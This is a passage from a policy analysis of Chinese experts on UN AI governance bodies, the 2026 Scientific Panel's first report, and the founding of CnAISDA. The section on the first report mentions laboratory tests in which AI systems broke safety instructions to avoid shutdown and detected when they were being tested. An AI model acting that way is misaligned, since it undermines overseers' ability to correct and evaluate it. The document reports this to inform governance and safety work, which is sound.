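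They also doubted that older agencies were good models. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear programmes because these use a few specific materials, and states control much of the supply. AI has no equivalent material, companies hold many of its strongest capabilities, and the members expected weapons that use AI to be cheap to build and easy to hide.

The members named developments that could change their minds:

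- a prospect that someone would develop AI systems that nobody could control or contain;
- the use of systems that investigators could not trace to a person, company or state;
- signs of "superintelligence", which they did not see in the systems of 2024.

The members warned that AI is so fast, autonomous and opaque that waiting for a threat to emerge could make any response too late. Yet they proposed to keep watch through the scientific panel and the dialogue, so that the world would not be surprised. That works only if the warning comes early enough for governments to negotiate an agreement. The members' own account of chemical weapons is discouraging, since it took from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 until 1993 to reach a full convention.

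The members also had good reason to be cautious. Inspectors need rules to enforce, and in 2024 governments had agreed on none. A weak agency might also have used up the political will for a stronger one. The members could still have recommended that governments start drafting the rules, which would have taken little effort and shortened the delay later.

The advisory body called global governance of every aspect of AI "impossible and undesirable", given how far states' interests diverge. It did not want the UN to write its own technical standards. Its proposed fund would not guarantee anyone access to the most advanced computing, and its proposed data framework would not create new legal rights.

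### Catastrophic risk and safety institutes

The members wrote little about extinction. Their closing discussion of institutions mentioned meeting people who feared "division and unemployment, and even extinction", and a footnote in the executive summary cited the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk. They did not claim to know whether a utopian or a dystopian future was more likely, and they chose to focus on near-term opportunities and risks. The report is far more reserved about extinction than Zeng's speech to the Security Council.

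The Advisory Body treated loss of control as a possibility for later. It listed this among the developments that might justify an agency, and a footnote suggests that governments could one day debate a ban on uncontrollable systems. The expert poll seemed to support this order of priorities. Of 14 kinds of harm, only two worried fewer than half the respondents, and one of these was unintended autonomous action by AI systems, such as escaping human control. But the question covered only the next 18 months, so someone who feared losing control of AI in ten years could honestly have answered "not concerned".

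The members were firmer on weapons. They wrote that nobody should automate decisions to kill and urged governments to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026.

The members approved of AI safety institutes but gave them no role, and none of their seven recommendations would have connected the institutes to one another or to the UN. They described the institutes as one way countries were filling gaps at home, and named Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union as places with such institutes or similar AI offices. China was not on the list, and CnAISDA did not yet exist. The members thought that consistent methods across institutes would let AI systems meet high safety standards internationally. They added that safety depends partly on context, so people from many cultures should help write the standards. They also noted that standards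 bodies had no agreed definition of "safety", a problem made worse in Chinese because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

### Objections to the body and its report

In its press release *Proposals for Global Governance of AI* (2024), the UN called the body the world's "most representative expert group" on the subject. That claim is hard to reconcile with the rule that members served in a personal capacity. If they spoke only for themselves, the group could be representative only by including many kinds of people. It did fairly well on geography by that measure, but one official chose the members, and they could not commit the countries listed after their names.

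Companies were a more serious problem. Guterres had worried about the power of a few countries and companies, yet a Google executive, James Manyika, co-chaired the body, and senior staff of Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony were members. The country list makes this less obvious because it places Manyika under Zimbabwe, OpenAI's Mira Murati under Albania and Microsoft's Natasha Crampton under New Zealand, with only three people under the United States. Under its terms of reference, the body also had to respect "industry prerogatives". No one from a Chinese company was a member, so the firms building China's most capable models had no counterpart to Murati on the body.

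The UN answers that these people also sat in a personal capacity, next to critics of the industry such as Abeba Birhane, who audits the data that companies use to train AI. The text gives this some support, since the members criticised the concentration of wealth and decision-making in a few companies. The answer is weaker on enforcement, because some organisations that commented on the interim report wanted a new body with "muscle and teeth", and the members proposed a light office to act as "glue". They said they based this choice on what governments would accept and what the UN could do within a year. A critic could reply that 39 people chosen for their independence had less need than diplomats to anticipate what governments would accept.

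Commenters had also asked the members to act on their statements about inclusion. The proposed fund and training network respond to that request, though governments would still have to pay for them.

### What can be traced to the two Chinese members

A notice at the front of the United Nations report describes the text as "a majority consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members claimed "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "not unanimous". Readers therefore cannot infer that any member, including Zeng and Zhang, even tolerated every sentence.

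The members attached no record of votes or dissents to the text. None of the four members who held named offices was Chinese. Two of the four were the co-rapporteurs, Ian Bremmer of the political risk firm Eurasia Group and Marietje Schaake of Stanford University. Rapporteurs usually do much of the drafting, so wording is more likely to come from them or from Gill's staff than from an ordinary member. The text shows a split in one place, where it reports that "some Advisory Body members" thought AI trained on a person's own data, and acting as that person's main companion, could be a turning point for human beings. This resembles Zeng's complaint to the Council about machines that pretend to be human, but it could also have come from other members, who included a friar who lectures on the ethics of technology and an anthropologist of digital culture.

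A passage could be credited to Zeng or Zhang only if it contained a view that one of them had expressed, that few colleagues shared, and that someone reported them arguing for. Several passages meet the first condition, but none clearly meets the other two.

The passage on weapons is close to what both Zeng and China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, had told the Council, but it may reflect other influences, since 120 states already supported a treaty and Guterres wanted negotiators to finish one by 2026. Another member, the Mexican lawyer Jimena Viveros, was writing a doctoral thesis on AI and autonomous weapons.

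The passages on developing countries are closer to Beijing's diplomacy, including Zhang Jun's complaint about "exclusive clubs". The members criticised "selective plurilateralism", meaning rule-making among a chosen few, and made capacity-building a major theme. In 2024 the General Assembly also adopted a resolution on AI capacity-building, which a Chinese vice-minister later counted among China's initiatives, according to China Daily's *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI* (2026). Yet members from Senegal, Kenya, Pakistan, and Trinidad and Tobago had their own reasons to object to clubs that left their countries out. A UN advisory body is also likely to conclude that the UN should do more.

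Shared phrases are even weaker evidence. The members wrote that governance must "keep pace with technological evolution", and two years later China's UN ambassador told a meeting that it "must keep pace with the times" (Fu 2026, *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*), but almost any official speech on AI contains a line like this.

The report and Beijing's position differed on an international AI agency. Eight days before Guterres announced the body, Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, in which China supported discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. The body's members declined to recommend one. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the Chinese members carried their government's requests into the report, because supporting discussions commits a government to almost nothing, and Beijing may not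 have wanted an agency with powers of inspection.

A second difference is that the members put human rights at the centre of AI governance and criticised AI-enabled surveillance, a subject Zeng had left out of his speech to the Council. He and Zhang either did not resist this or did not succeed. Beijing had less reason to object than one might expect, because in March 2024 the General Assembly had unanimously adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which the members cited in support of a rights-based approach.

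In what they have published about their seats, Zeng and Zhang present them as credentials and do not describe any drafts, arguments or compromises. Zeng's list of advisory posts on BrainCog puts his UN membership first, above his post as co-chair of an AI committee at the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation, which he took up during the UN term. Zhang's speaker page at DES lists "United Nations" as her company.

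Zeng and Zhang probably influenced the text about as much as most ordinary members did, mainly through discussion. Because both advised Chinese ministries, their colleagues may also have avoided wording that Beijing was sure to reject. Working drafts or an account from one of the rapporteurs could test that guess.

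## Seats at UNESCO, the WHO and UNIDIR, and the Scientific Panel of 2026

Zeng had four years of experience in UN expert groups when he joined the Advisory Body. According to BrainCog, he joined a World Health Organization (WHO) group on AI in health in 2019 and a UNESCO group on AI ethics in 2020. Both agencies issued guidance in 2021, two years before he addressed the Security Council. After the Advisory Body finished, governments created a longer-lasting expert panel, which has no members from the Beijing institutes.

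### Two drafting groups and a fellowship

The WHO published *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* in June 2021, after about two years of work by experts it had appointed. The first of its six principles is that people should stay in control of medical decisions, and the others cover safety, transparency, accountability, fairness and sustainability. The guidance is not binding on health ministries.

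UNESCO's director-general appointed 24 experts, who drafted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2020. Negotiators for the member states revised the draft in 2021, and UNESCO's General Conference adopted it that November. Because of these revisions, Zeng's contribution is even harder to isolate than his contribution to the Advisory Body's report.

The Recommendation includes a rule that people should not, in general, hand life-and-death decisions to AI systems. Zeng told the Council much the same in 2023, but diplomats discussing autonomous weapons had been making the point for years, so the similarity is weak evidence of who wrote the rule. The text also rules out using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Zeng did not raise surveillance with the Council, though he may have been free to, since Beijing had already accepted the Recommendation. Accepting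 it committed Beijing to little, because UNESCO recommendations are not legally binding.

By then Zeng was also advising China's National Commission for UNESCO, which connects the country with the agency, so he was advising both China and UNESCO while the text was under negotiation. This was not improper, since national commissions exist partly to bring scholars into UNESCO's work, but he was not independent of his government.

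Since 2022 Zeng has belonged to a second UNESCO group, which works on putting the Recommendation into practice. UNESCO's best-known tool for this is a 2023 questionnaire that helps governments find gaps in their laws and institutions. Again, there is no good evidence of what he contributed.

His fellowship at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is the least substantial of his posts. UNIDIR's profile includes a UN email address for him and describes him as a non-resident senior fellow, which normally means an outside associate, not a member of staff. Disarmament fits his other work, since he also founded a network on military AI and arms control. But the profile gives no start date, project or publication, and BrainCog's list of his advisory posts does not include the fellowship. The fellowship shows little more than that a UN research institute wanted to be associated with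 him.

### How governments built the Scientific Panel

The Advisory Body had recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, and governments promised both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. They took another eleven months to agree on the details in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

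The Panel's main duty is to review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts and publish one report a year. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members may describe a problem but not tell governments what to do. The Panel presents its findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

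Governments also confined both bodies to "the non-military domain", which excluded most of what Zeng had raised at the Security Council, including human control over weapons and over the decision to use nuclear arms. The Panel has applied the limit strictly. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) places even the malicious use of chemical and biological technology outside the Panel's mandate where it concerns the military.

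No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, a limit meant to keep any one country or employer from dominating. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest, and UN employees could not serve. Governments could nominate people, but anyone could apply through the open call. The posts are unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*.

Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the UN's telecommunication agency, its digital office and UNESCO had reviewed the candidates. He announced his list of 40 on 4 February 2026, and the Assembly voted on it eight days later. The United States, which had let the resolution pass in August, demanded a recorded vote and called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The UN's meeting summary, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial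 Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine).

Ukraine abstained because, although its representative supported the Panel, he or she objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing his links to Russian institutions and a state-owned bank. The objection is relevant to how much weight "personal capacity" should carry. The summary records no such objection to the Chinese members. Britain's representative asked more generally that the members agree on and publish rules for writing reports and handling disagreements.

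| | Advisory Body | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 39 | 40 |
| Term | 12 months from October 2023 | Three years from 12 February 2026 |
| Who appointed them | The Secretary-General | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| People considered | More than 2,000 nominations | More than 2,600 candidates |
| Task | Recommend how to govern AI | Assess the research, without prescribing policy |
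| Military AI | Covered | Excluded |
| Members listed under China | Zeng Yi, Zhang Linghan | Song Haitao, Wang Jian |

### The Chinese members

The UN's list of members in the preliminary report gives names and countries but not employers, so the affiliations here come from Chinese sources. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) describes Wang as the founder of Alibaba Cloud, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and the director of ZJ Lab, a research laboratory in Zhejiang province. Song is president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which is separate from the better-known Shanghai AI Laboratory.

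English-language notices have misstated Song's post. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Global Top 40! United Nations Announces Membership List* (2026) calls him "President of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute", and Li's China Daily article *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists* (2026) calls him dean of both. The most likely explanation is a mistranslation of a title that means president of the university's AI research institute. Fudan mentions only the institute.

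Neither Wang nor Song is based in Beijing or works for BAAI, the Institute of Automation or Beijing-AISI. Zeng and Zhang Linghan were specialists in ethics and law, while Fudan credits Wang with work on cloud computing and Song with linking technical innovation to policy and industry. Wang has also built a large Chinese technology business, which no member of the Advisory Body had done.

Zeng's absence from the Panel does not mean that the UN dropped him, since none of the Advisory Body's 39 members has a seat on it, although one of them, Amandeep Singh Gill, now coordinates its secretariat. The limit of two members per nationality also ruled out every other Chinese candidate once Song and Wang were chosen. It is not known whether Zeng applied or who put forward Song and Wang.

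Zhang Linghan was still commenting from outside. Li reports that she expected the Panel to give policymakers an objective picture of AI and, in a global AI crisis, to activate "a coordinated response mechanism". The first expectation matches the resolution, but governments gave the Panel no emergency role or power to coordinate a response. The Panel can write a thematic brief about an incident, and its co-chairs can brief the Assembly up to twice a year.

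Song and Wang serve in a "personal capacity", but they also have the legal status of UN "experts on mission", and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government about the work. This promise does not change who pays their salaries or what they already believe. The panel's finished text, like the Advisory Body's, carries a notice of "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", so readers cannot tell which findings either man supported.

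### The first report

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, about three months after its first meeting. The members had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who has briefed the Security Council on AI, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

The Panel went further on loss of control than the Advisory Body, which in 2024 had treated uncontrollable AI as a development that might one day justify a new agency. The Panel wrote that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are currently lacking. It cited laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and evidence that leading models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Researchers design such tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the results show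 that it can happen, but not how often it would in ordinary use. They still give the concern an experimental basis that Zeng's speech to the Council lacked, since he had argued mostly from what AI does not understand.

There is no sign that the stronger language came from the Chinese members. Bengio had been warning about loss of control for years, and three more years of experiments would have pushed most panels in the same direction. In a statement the United Nations (2026) released with the report, he said science cannot currently guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm". The report is more cautious in places. The members wrote that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

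Much of the report is about the unequal distribution of AI. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. According to Fudan's commentary, Song and Wang helped the report reflect the perspective of the Global South (developing countries). That is a strange role for two scientists from China, which ranks second in both models and computing power. The report's passage on open models more obviously suits Chinese interests, since it credits Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek with giving such models "a powerful impetus".

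The Panel cites the AGILE Index, a 2025 comparison by Zeng's group of how countries govern AI, for the narrow point that some governance instruments have no way of measuring results and others measure only inputs. It is one of 386 references, and researchers can be cited without holding a UN seat. Still, the citation is unusual in this history because it ties a specific statement in a UN document to work by a named Beijing researcher.

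The members named safety institutes as one way countries could build the skill to govern AI. They also listed places where developers, governments and scientists already talk, including Shanghai's World AI Conference and the international network of AI safety institutes, but did not list CnAISDA.

The Panel depends on donors. It thanked the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, but not China. Fudan's commentary reasonably warns that money from rich countries could bring their agendas with it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), lists an article by Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and others arguing that the report does not establish the Panel's independence. Dignum had been a member of the Advisory Body.

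### The Geneva session

The Panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues call the Dialogue the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies, academics and civil society. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies, saying this would politicise the evidence.

Before the meeting, organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop and use AI) first. Most other groups put safety first. Tanner and colleagues also describe a discussion among policy specialists later in July. Some thought the Panel's report had moved the UN beyond capacity-building into safety and security, while others found the Geneva talks abstract and the next steps unclear.

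The Panel's members have three-year terms, but the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Governments may decide whether to continue each body when they review the Global Digital Compact.

### Beijing's view and Zeng's

China welcomed both bodies. At the Dialogue's launch on 25 September 2025, Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, called the resolution "a significant step forward" and backed the UN as "the main channel" for governing AI. He set out five principles: sovereign equality, international law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and practical action. On sovereign equality, he wanted developing countries to have more say, so that wealthy nations would not govern AI alone. On international law, he warned against stretching the idea of national security and turning AI into "an instrument of hegemony",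 a complaint China's ambassador had also made to the Security Council in 2023.

Ma did not mention loss of control or any other catastrophic risk, although in 2023 the ambassador had asked for a way to "press the pause button". At the Panel's appointment in February 2026, China's representative asked it to make capacity-building a "core issue". Beijing therefore supports the UN's new bodies mainly as places where developing countries can gain influence and technology. Many governments want the same. When the Assembly adopted the resolution in August 2025, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, called for "robust capacity-building", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

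Eight days after Ma's speech, Zeng described the UN's role slightly differently on the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. "We cannot expect one platform to solve all problems," he said in CGTN's *Expert* (2025). He said the G20, the BRICS group and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization could each deal with their own challenges, and the UN should "inspire different mechanisms" and draw their efforts together. CGTN introduced him as a member of the UN's Advisory Body, whose term had ended almost a year before.

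In 2023 Zeng had asked the Security Council for a working group and wanted the UN to build a global framework. By 2025 he described a more modest role for the UN, or at least stressed a more modest part of that role. The change fits his government's plans, because Ma had just proposed that the Dialogue and China's own planned World AI Cooperation Organization should reinforce each other. The programme also took its title from the Global Governance Initiative that Xi Jinping had announced that year. But Zeng's point is reasonable regardless of those plans. The United States voted against the Panel and took part in Geneva only at working level, so if the UN tried to govern AI alone, it would do so without the country that has most of the computing power.

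The platforms Zeng named are the weak part of his argument. The G20, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization all have limited memberships, and the Advisory Body on which he served had criticised rule-making among a chosen few. His plan avoids that problem only if the UN can bring the results of such groups back to other countries, and the Dialogue gives the UN few means to do so. Each session ends with a non-binding summary by its co-chairs. The one stronger provision applies to New York in 2027, when the co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about which parts of AI governance to prioritise.

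## How the China AI Safety and Development Association was formed and launched

While Zeng Yi sat on UN bodies as an individual expert, China had no national counterpart to the AI safety institutes that other governments were setting up. Britain and the United States announced the first institutes at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Several Chinese groups then competed to become the national institute, while the foreign institutes formed an international network without China. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) became China's counterpart in February 2025.

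### From Bletchley to Seoul

Britain invited China to Bletchley despite fierce opposition. Some American officials reportedly objected too, according to *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, a November 2024 article by Elmgren and Guest in the newsletter ChinaTalk. By signing the Bletchley Declaration, the Chinese delegation accepted that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories also resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety.

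An advisory body to the science ministry had already published ethical norms in 2021 that included keeping AI under human control. Its chair, Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, later became one of CnAISDA's main public figures. Zeng and other Chinese academics signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk in May 2023, and in October several prominent Chinese scientists joined Western colleagues in an open letter from Oxford that called for coordinated global action. At Bletchley they also saw a new kind of institution they could copy. Singer and colleagues write that the British and American institutes made some of China's leading AI thinkers increasingly keen to have their own.

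The Chinese government was slower to commit. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments declared a shared ambition to build a network of safety institutes. Chinese representatives attended but did not sign the declaration. The Chinese company Zhipu AI signed a separate set of voluntary safety commitments for developers.

### The Third Plenum and the rival bids

The subject became more prominent in China that summer. In June several Chinese panellists at BAAI's annual conference welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute, and Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that month. In July the Tsinghua computer scientists Andrew Yao, the only Turing Award winner in China, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, publicly urged China to establish an institute and join the growing international group.

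At the Third Plenum that month, the Communist Party's leaders set out economic and social plans for the next five years. Their decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system" in a passage about large threats to the public, such as pandemics and cyberattacks. This placement made some observers think that the leadership now took frontier AI safety seriously.

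The wording only partly supports that reading. *Anquan* means both safety and security, so the sentence could refer to almost any danger from AI. The party's official explainer mentioned risks to employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations", and a system that limits those risks would not need to test whether a model could escape human control. One senior official, from Jiangsu province, interpreted the goal in a way closer to the foreign meaning, in a People's Daily article that called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable. The decision also described a system of supervision, which is a regulator's job, and the British and American institutes are not regulators.

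Local governments had already begun to act. Shanghai set up its AI Safety and Governance Laboratory on 8 July, a week before the plenum opened, so it cannot have been responding to the published decision. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, the laboratory was a partnership between a research centre at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a municipal body that tests and certifies information security. Beijing followed on 3 September with Beijing-AISI, Zeng's municipal institute, where his deputy was Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT).

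Elmgren and Guest thought both cities were "not-so-subtly vying" for promotion to the national level. The Beijing institute's abbreviation was the clearest sign of this. The institute also hosted a meeting with the British institute in October. Singer and colleagues add that several websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese safety institute, while people in the field debated who would lead the real one.

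Zeng's part in this is unclear. In a speech at the United Nations in September 2024, five months before the launch, he showed a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" and presented it as roughly the equivalent of a safety institute. That name is an exact translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name. DigiChina found the same Chinese name in use that month, with a slightly different English translation, on a website that did not identify any person or organisation behind it. Yet in late October and early November, AI policy experts in Beijing were still saying that China had not announced its counterpart to a safety institute.

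Zeng may have been describing a plan that officials had already approved in outline, or promoting a project of his own whose name others later adopted. The slide shows that the name and the idea of a network were in circulation by September 2024, but not that Zeng founded CnAISDA. The association's eventual home at Tsinghua, not at the Institute of Automation, suggests that he was at most one of several founders. He was also still serving on the UN Advisory Body in a personal capacity, and a slide about a national network made him look more like a spokesman for China than that role implied.

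### China's absence from San Francisco

The US Commerce Department hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The ten initial members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Some Chinese experts took part in a few of the meetings as individuals, but China was not a member.

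Observers offered three explanations, though DigiChina considered the true story unclear. One was that China had been too slow because its institutions were competing for the role and had no precedent to follow. Elmgren and Guest suspected there might be similar manoeuvring inside the party and the state over an institute's location, staffing and purpose. The safety institutes abroad differed too much from one another to provide a model that could settle the argument.

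A second explanation was that the organisers wanted a group of like-minded partners and kept China out. A third was that China wants to lead in AI governance and would be embarrassed to follow a British and American invention. Elmgren and Guest point out that even Japan's institute has an English name, spelled out in Japanese characters. Creating an institute on a Western model and then receiving no invitation would have been even more embarrassing.

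The best explanation for China's absence from the meeting is that the organisers chose not to invite it. Elmgren and Guest note that Kenya and Australia were invited although neither had a safety institute at the time, and Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement either. This makes it harder to defend DigiChina's view that China's lack of an institute was at least part of the reason. In September the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had said that officials were still working out who might come "in terms of scientists", which suggests that the Americans were considering Chinese individuals but not a Chinese delegation.

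The rivalry at home explains better than fear of rejection why China had no institute by then. That fear could still have prolonged the delay, since officials who expected Washington to refuse a Chinese institute had little reason to settle the dispute over who would run it. This is plausible, but no Chinese official has confirmed it.

In the same article, Elmgren and Guest predicted that any Chinese institute would probably draw on existing organisations, either by "stitching together a consortium" or by borrowing their staff and ideas. They named seven people who might be involved, and at least four of them (Yao, Xue, Zeng and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory) later appeared among CnAISDA's leading figures.

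### The launch in Paris

In January 2025 France and India followed Canada in dividing the work of a safety institute among existing organisations instead of creating a new one. This gave China a foreign precedent for a network, which would let the government avoid choosing among Tsinghua, Beijing and Shanghai.

CnAISDA's website appeared shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris, and the official list of side events described the association as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". On 10 February, the day before the launch, someone at a Tony Blair Institute forum in Paris asked Fu Ying why China had no safety institute. Fu is a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now heads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). According to the bilingual account in CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), she replied that China had set up an equivalent "with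 government support", and that it was a network so that the many Chinese ministries, institutions and companies already working on AI safety could all take part.

The launch took place on 11 February. The organisers' account, the Institute for AI International Governance's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), records more than 60 experts, over 150 registrations and an online audience of more than 140,000. The institute, which Xue leads at Tsinghua, organised the event with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Xue chaired it and said that China had created the association to carry out Xi Jinping's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, and that it would represent China in dialogue with safety institutes around the world.

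In the organisers' summary, the foreign guests spoke most directly about extreme risks. Max Tegmark, an American physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued that powerful AI systems should have to pass safety evaluations before release, as medicines do. Duncan Cass-Beggs, of the Canadian-based Centre for International Governance Innovation, discussed the loss of control over frontier AI. Yao mentioned "many risks and challenges" and stressed cooperation. The other Chinese speakers covered legislation, the industry's safety commitments, the stages of progress towards artificial general intelligence, and uses of AI in farming and medicine. The summary may leave out sharper remarks, and Yao had been blunter the year before, when he told a Shanghai conference that without action "we are going to be eliminated". Still, an official or journalist reading the summary would not guess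 that the association's founders included some of the people in China who have warned most strongly about catastrophic risk.

Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended the Paris summit as Xi's special representative. Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025) reported his message that China would work with others to promote development and safeguard security. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit*, by someone who attended several of the side events, describes his delegation as low-key. The professors at the side event also claimed to represent China, whereas Zeng had spoken only for himself at the Security Council.

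### Members, experts and government support

CnAISDA has eight listed members.

| Member | Type of institution | Relevant work or role |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University | Contact point for the association; its policy institute brings Chinese and foreign experts together |
| Peking University | University | One research group works on aligning AI with human values |
| Institute of Automation | Institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng's research on AI ethics and safety |
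| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Government-backed research institute | Safety sessions at its conferences; dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed research institute | Tests for harmful content, manipulation and help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute | Helped to organise the launch |
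| CAICT | Think tank under the industry ministry | Runs the Fangsheng evaluation platform |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Research and service body under the industry ministry | Little previous work on AI safety |

CCID's inclusion is surprising. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and part of its work supports the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide administrative services, as it does for trade associations, or that it might represent development interests among institutions more focused on safety. Nothing published about the association's work shows which explanation is right.

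Before the launch, IAPS named five Chinese bodies as the most promising partners for foreign safety institutes. Four are in CnAISDA, either as members or through Tsinghua. The missing one is Technical Committee 260, the part of the national standards body that writes China's main AI safety and security standards. Its voluntary framework for managing AI risks already covers biological weapons and loss of human control, so a foreign institute that wanted to discuss standards would still have to look outside CnAISDA. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which enforces the rules on generative AI, is not a member either, and no listed member has the legal power to regulate a developer.

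Tsinghua is the centre of the network. The association's phone number and address are there, and Tsinghua people are prominent among its experts. Besides Yao, Xue and Zeng, the people on its website include Zhou Bowen, Wei Kai of CAICT and Xu Wei of Tsinghua, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later AI Frontiers article by the same authors as the Carnegie study. Zeng and Wei, the heads of Beijing's rival bid, were therefore included in the national network, although their municipal institute was not. Fu was the association's most visible spokesperson in Paris, but in June 2025 the website did not mention her.

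Singer and colleagues could find no staff, research teams or budget belonging to CnAISDA itself, and its website was only in English. AI Frontiers reported the same in October 2025. The members' own employees presumably do any work the association carries out. This is a weakness if CnAISDA is seen as a safety institute, since testing advanced models takes engineers and computing power. It matters less if the association exists to give foreign institutes a point of contact. Before the launch, Elmgren and Guest had complained that foreigners had to work out for themselves which Chinese organisations had authority.

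Fu and the organisers said the association had "government support" but did not name the part of the government that gave it. MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* (2025) called the association "semi-governmental". Singer and colleagues thought the support might come from the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning ministry, which had recently become more involved in AI policy. AI Frontiers later reported that an official of the commission had publicly confirmed the government's backing. This makes the founders' claim much more credible, but it is still unclear whether the support consists of money, instructions or permission to use China's name. Money is the least likely of these, given the lack of a budget.

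The association seems to have changed little since its launch. In July 2026 the Institute for AI International Governance listed the same eight members and used the same English name in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), an account of a workshop that the association organised in Shanghai. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, by MIRI, an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of superhuman AI, names Xue, Zeng and Yao as leaders. In February 2025 the association had not announced a director, and the 2026 account gives Yao's titles at Tsinghua but no title in CnAISDA.

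In 2025 the organisers wrote that Chinese institutions had established the association with the government's support. In 2026 they wrote that the institutions had jointly "initiated" it and did not mention the government, though they repeated that it represents China. Standard descriptions like these change for many reasons, so this small difference is weak evidence of any change in the association's status.

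### One Chinese name and several English ones

The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally means "China AI Development and *Anquan* Research Network". The official English name puts "safety" before "development", leaves out "research" and replaces "network" with "association". Other English versions were in use before and during the launch.

| Date | Where the name appeared | English version |
|---|---|---|
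| June 2024 | Zeng's announcement, possibly of a different project | Chinese AI Safety Network |
| September 2024 | Zeng's slide at the UN | China AI Development and Safety Research Network |
| September 2024 | Anonymous website with the same Chinese name | China AI Development and Safety Network |
| February 2025 | The association's own website | China AI Safety and Development Association |
| February 2025 | Fu's remarks in Paris | Chinese AI Safety and Development Network |
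| February 2025 | Headline of the organisers' account | China AI Development and Safety Association |

Singer and colleagues regard the naming choices as "clearly strategic". The English name puts safety first for foreign audiences, who are looking for a counterpart to their own safety institutes, while the Chinese name puts development first because it is the government's main priority. "Association" may also have helped to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which China had not joined.

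The Chinese order follows the official formula of balancing development and security. The English order is weaker evidence of a careful message, because the organisers put "development" first in the headline of their account of the launch and "safety" first in the body. If they had been working hard to manage the emphasis, they would probably have noticed. The founders may have wanted a name that sounded like "AI safety institute" and then used it loosely.

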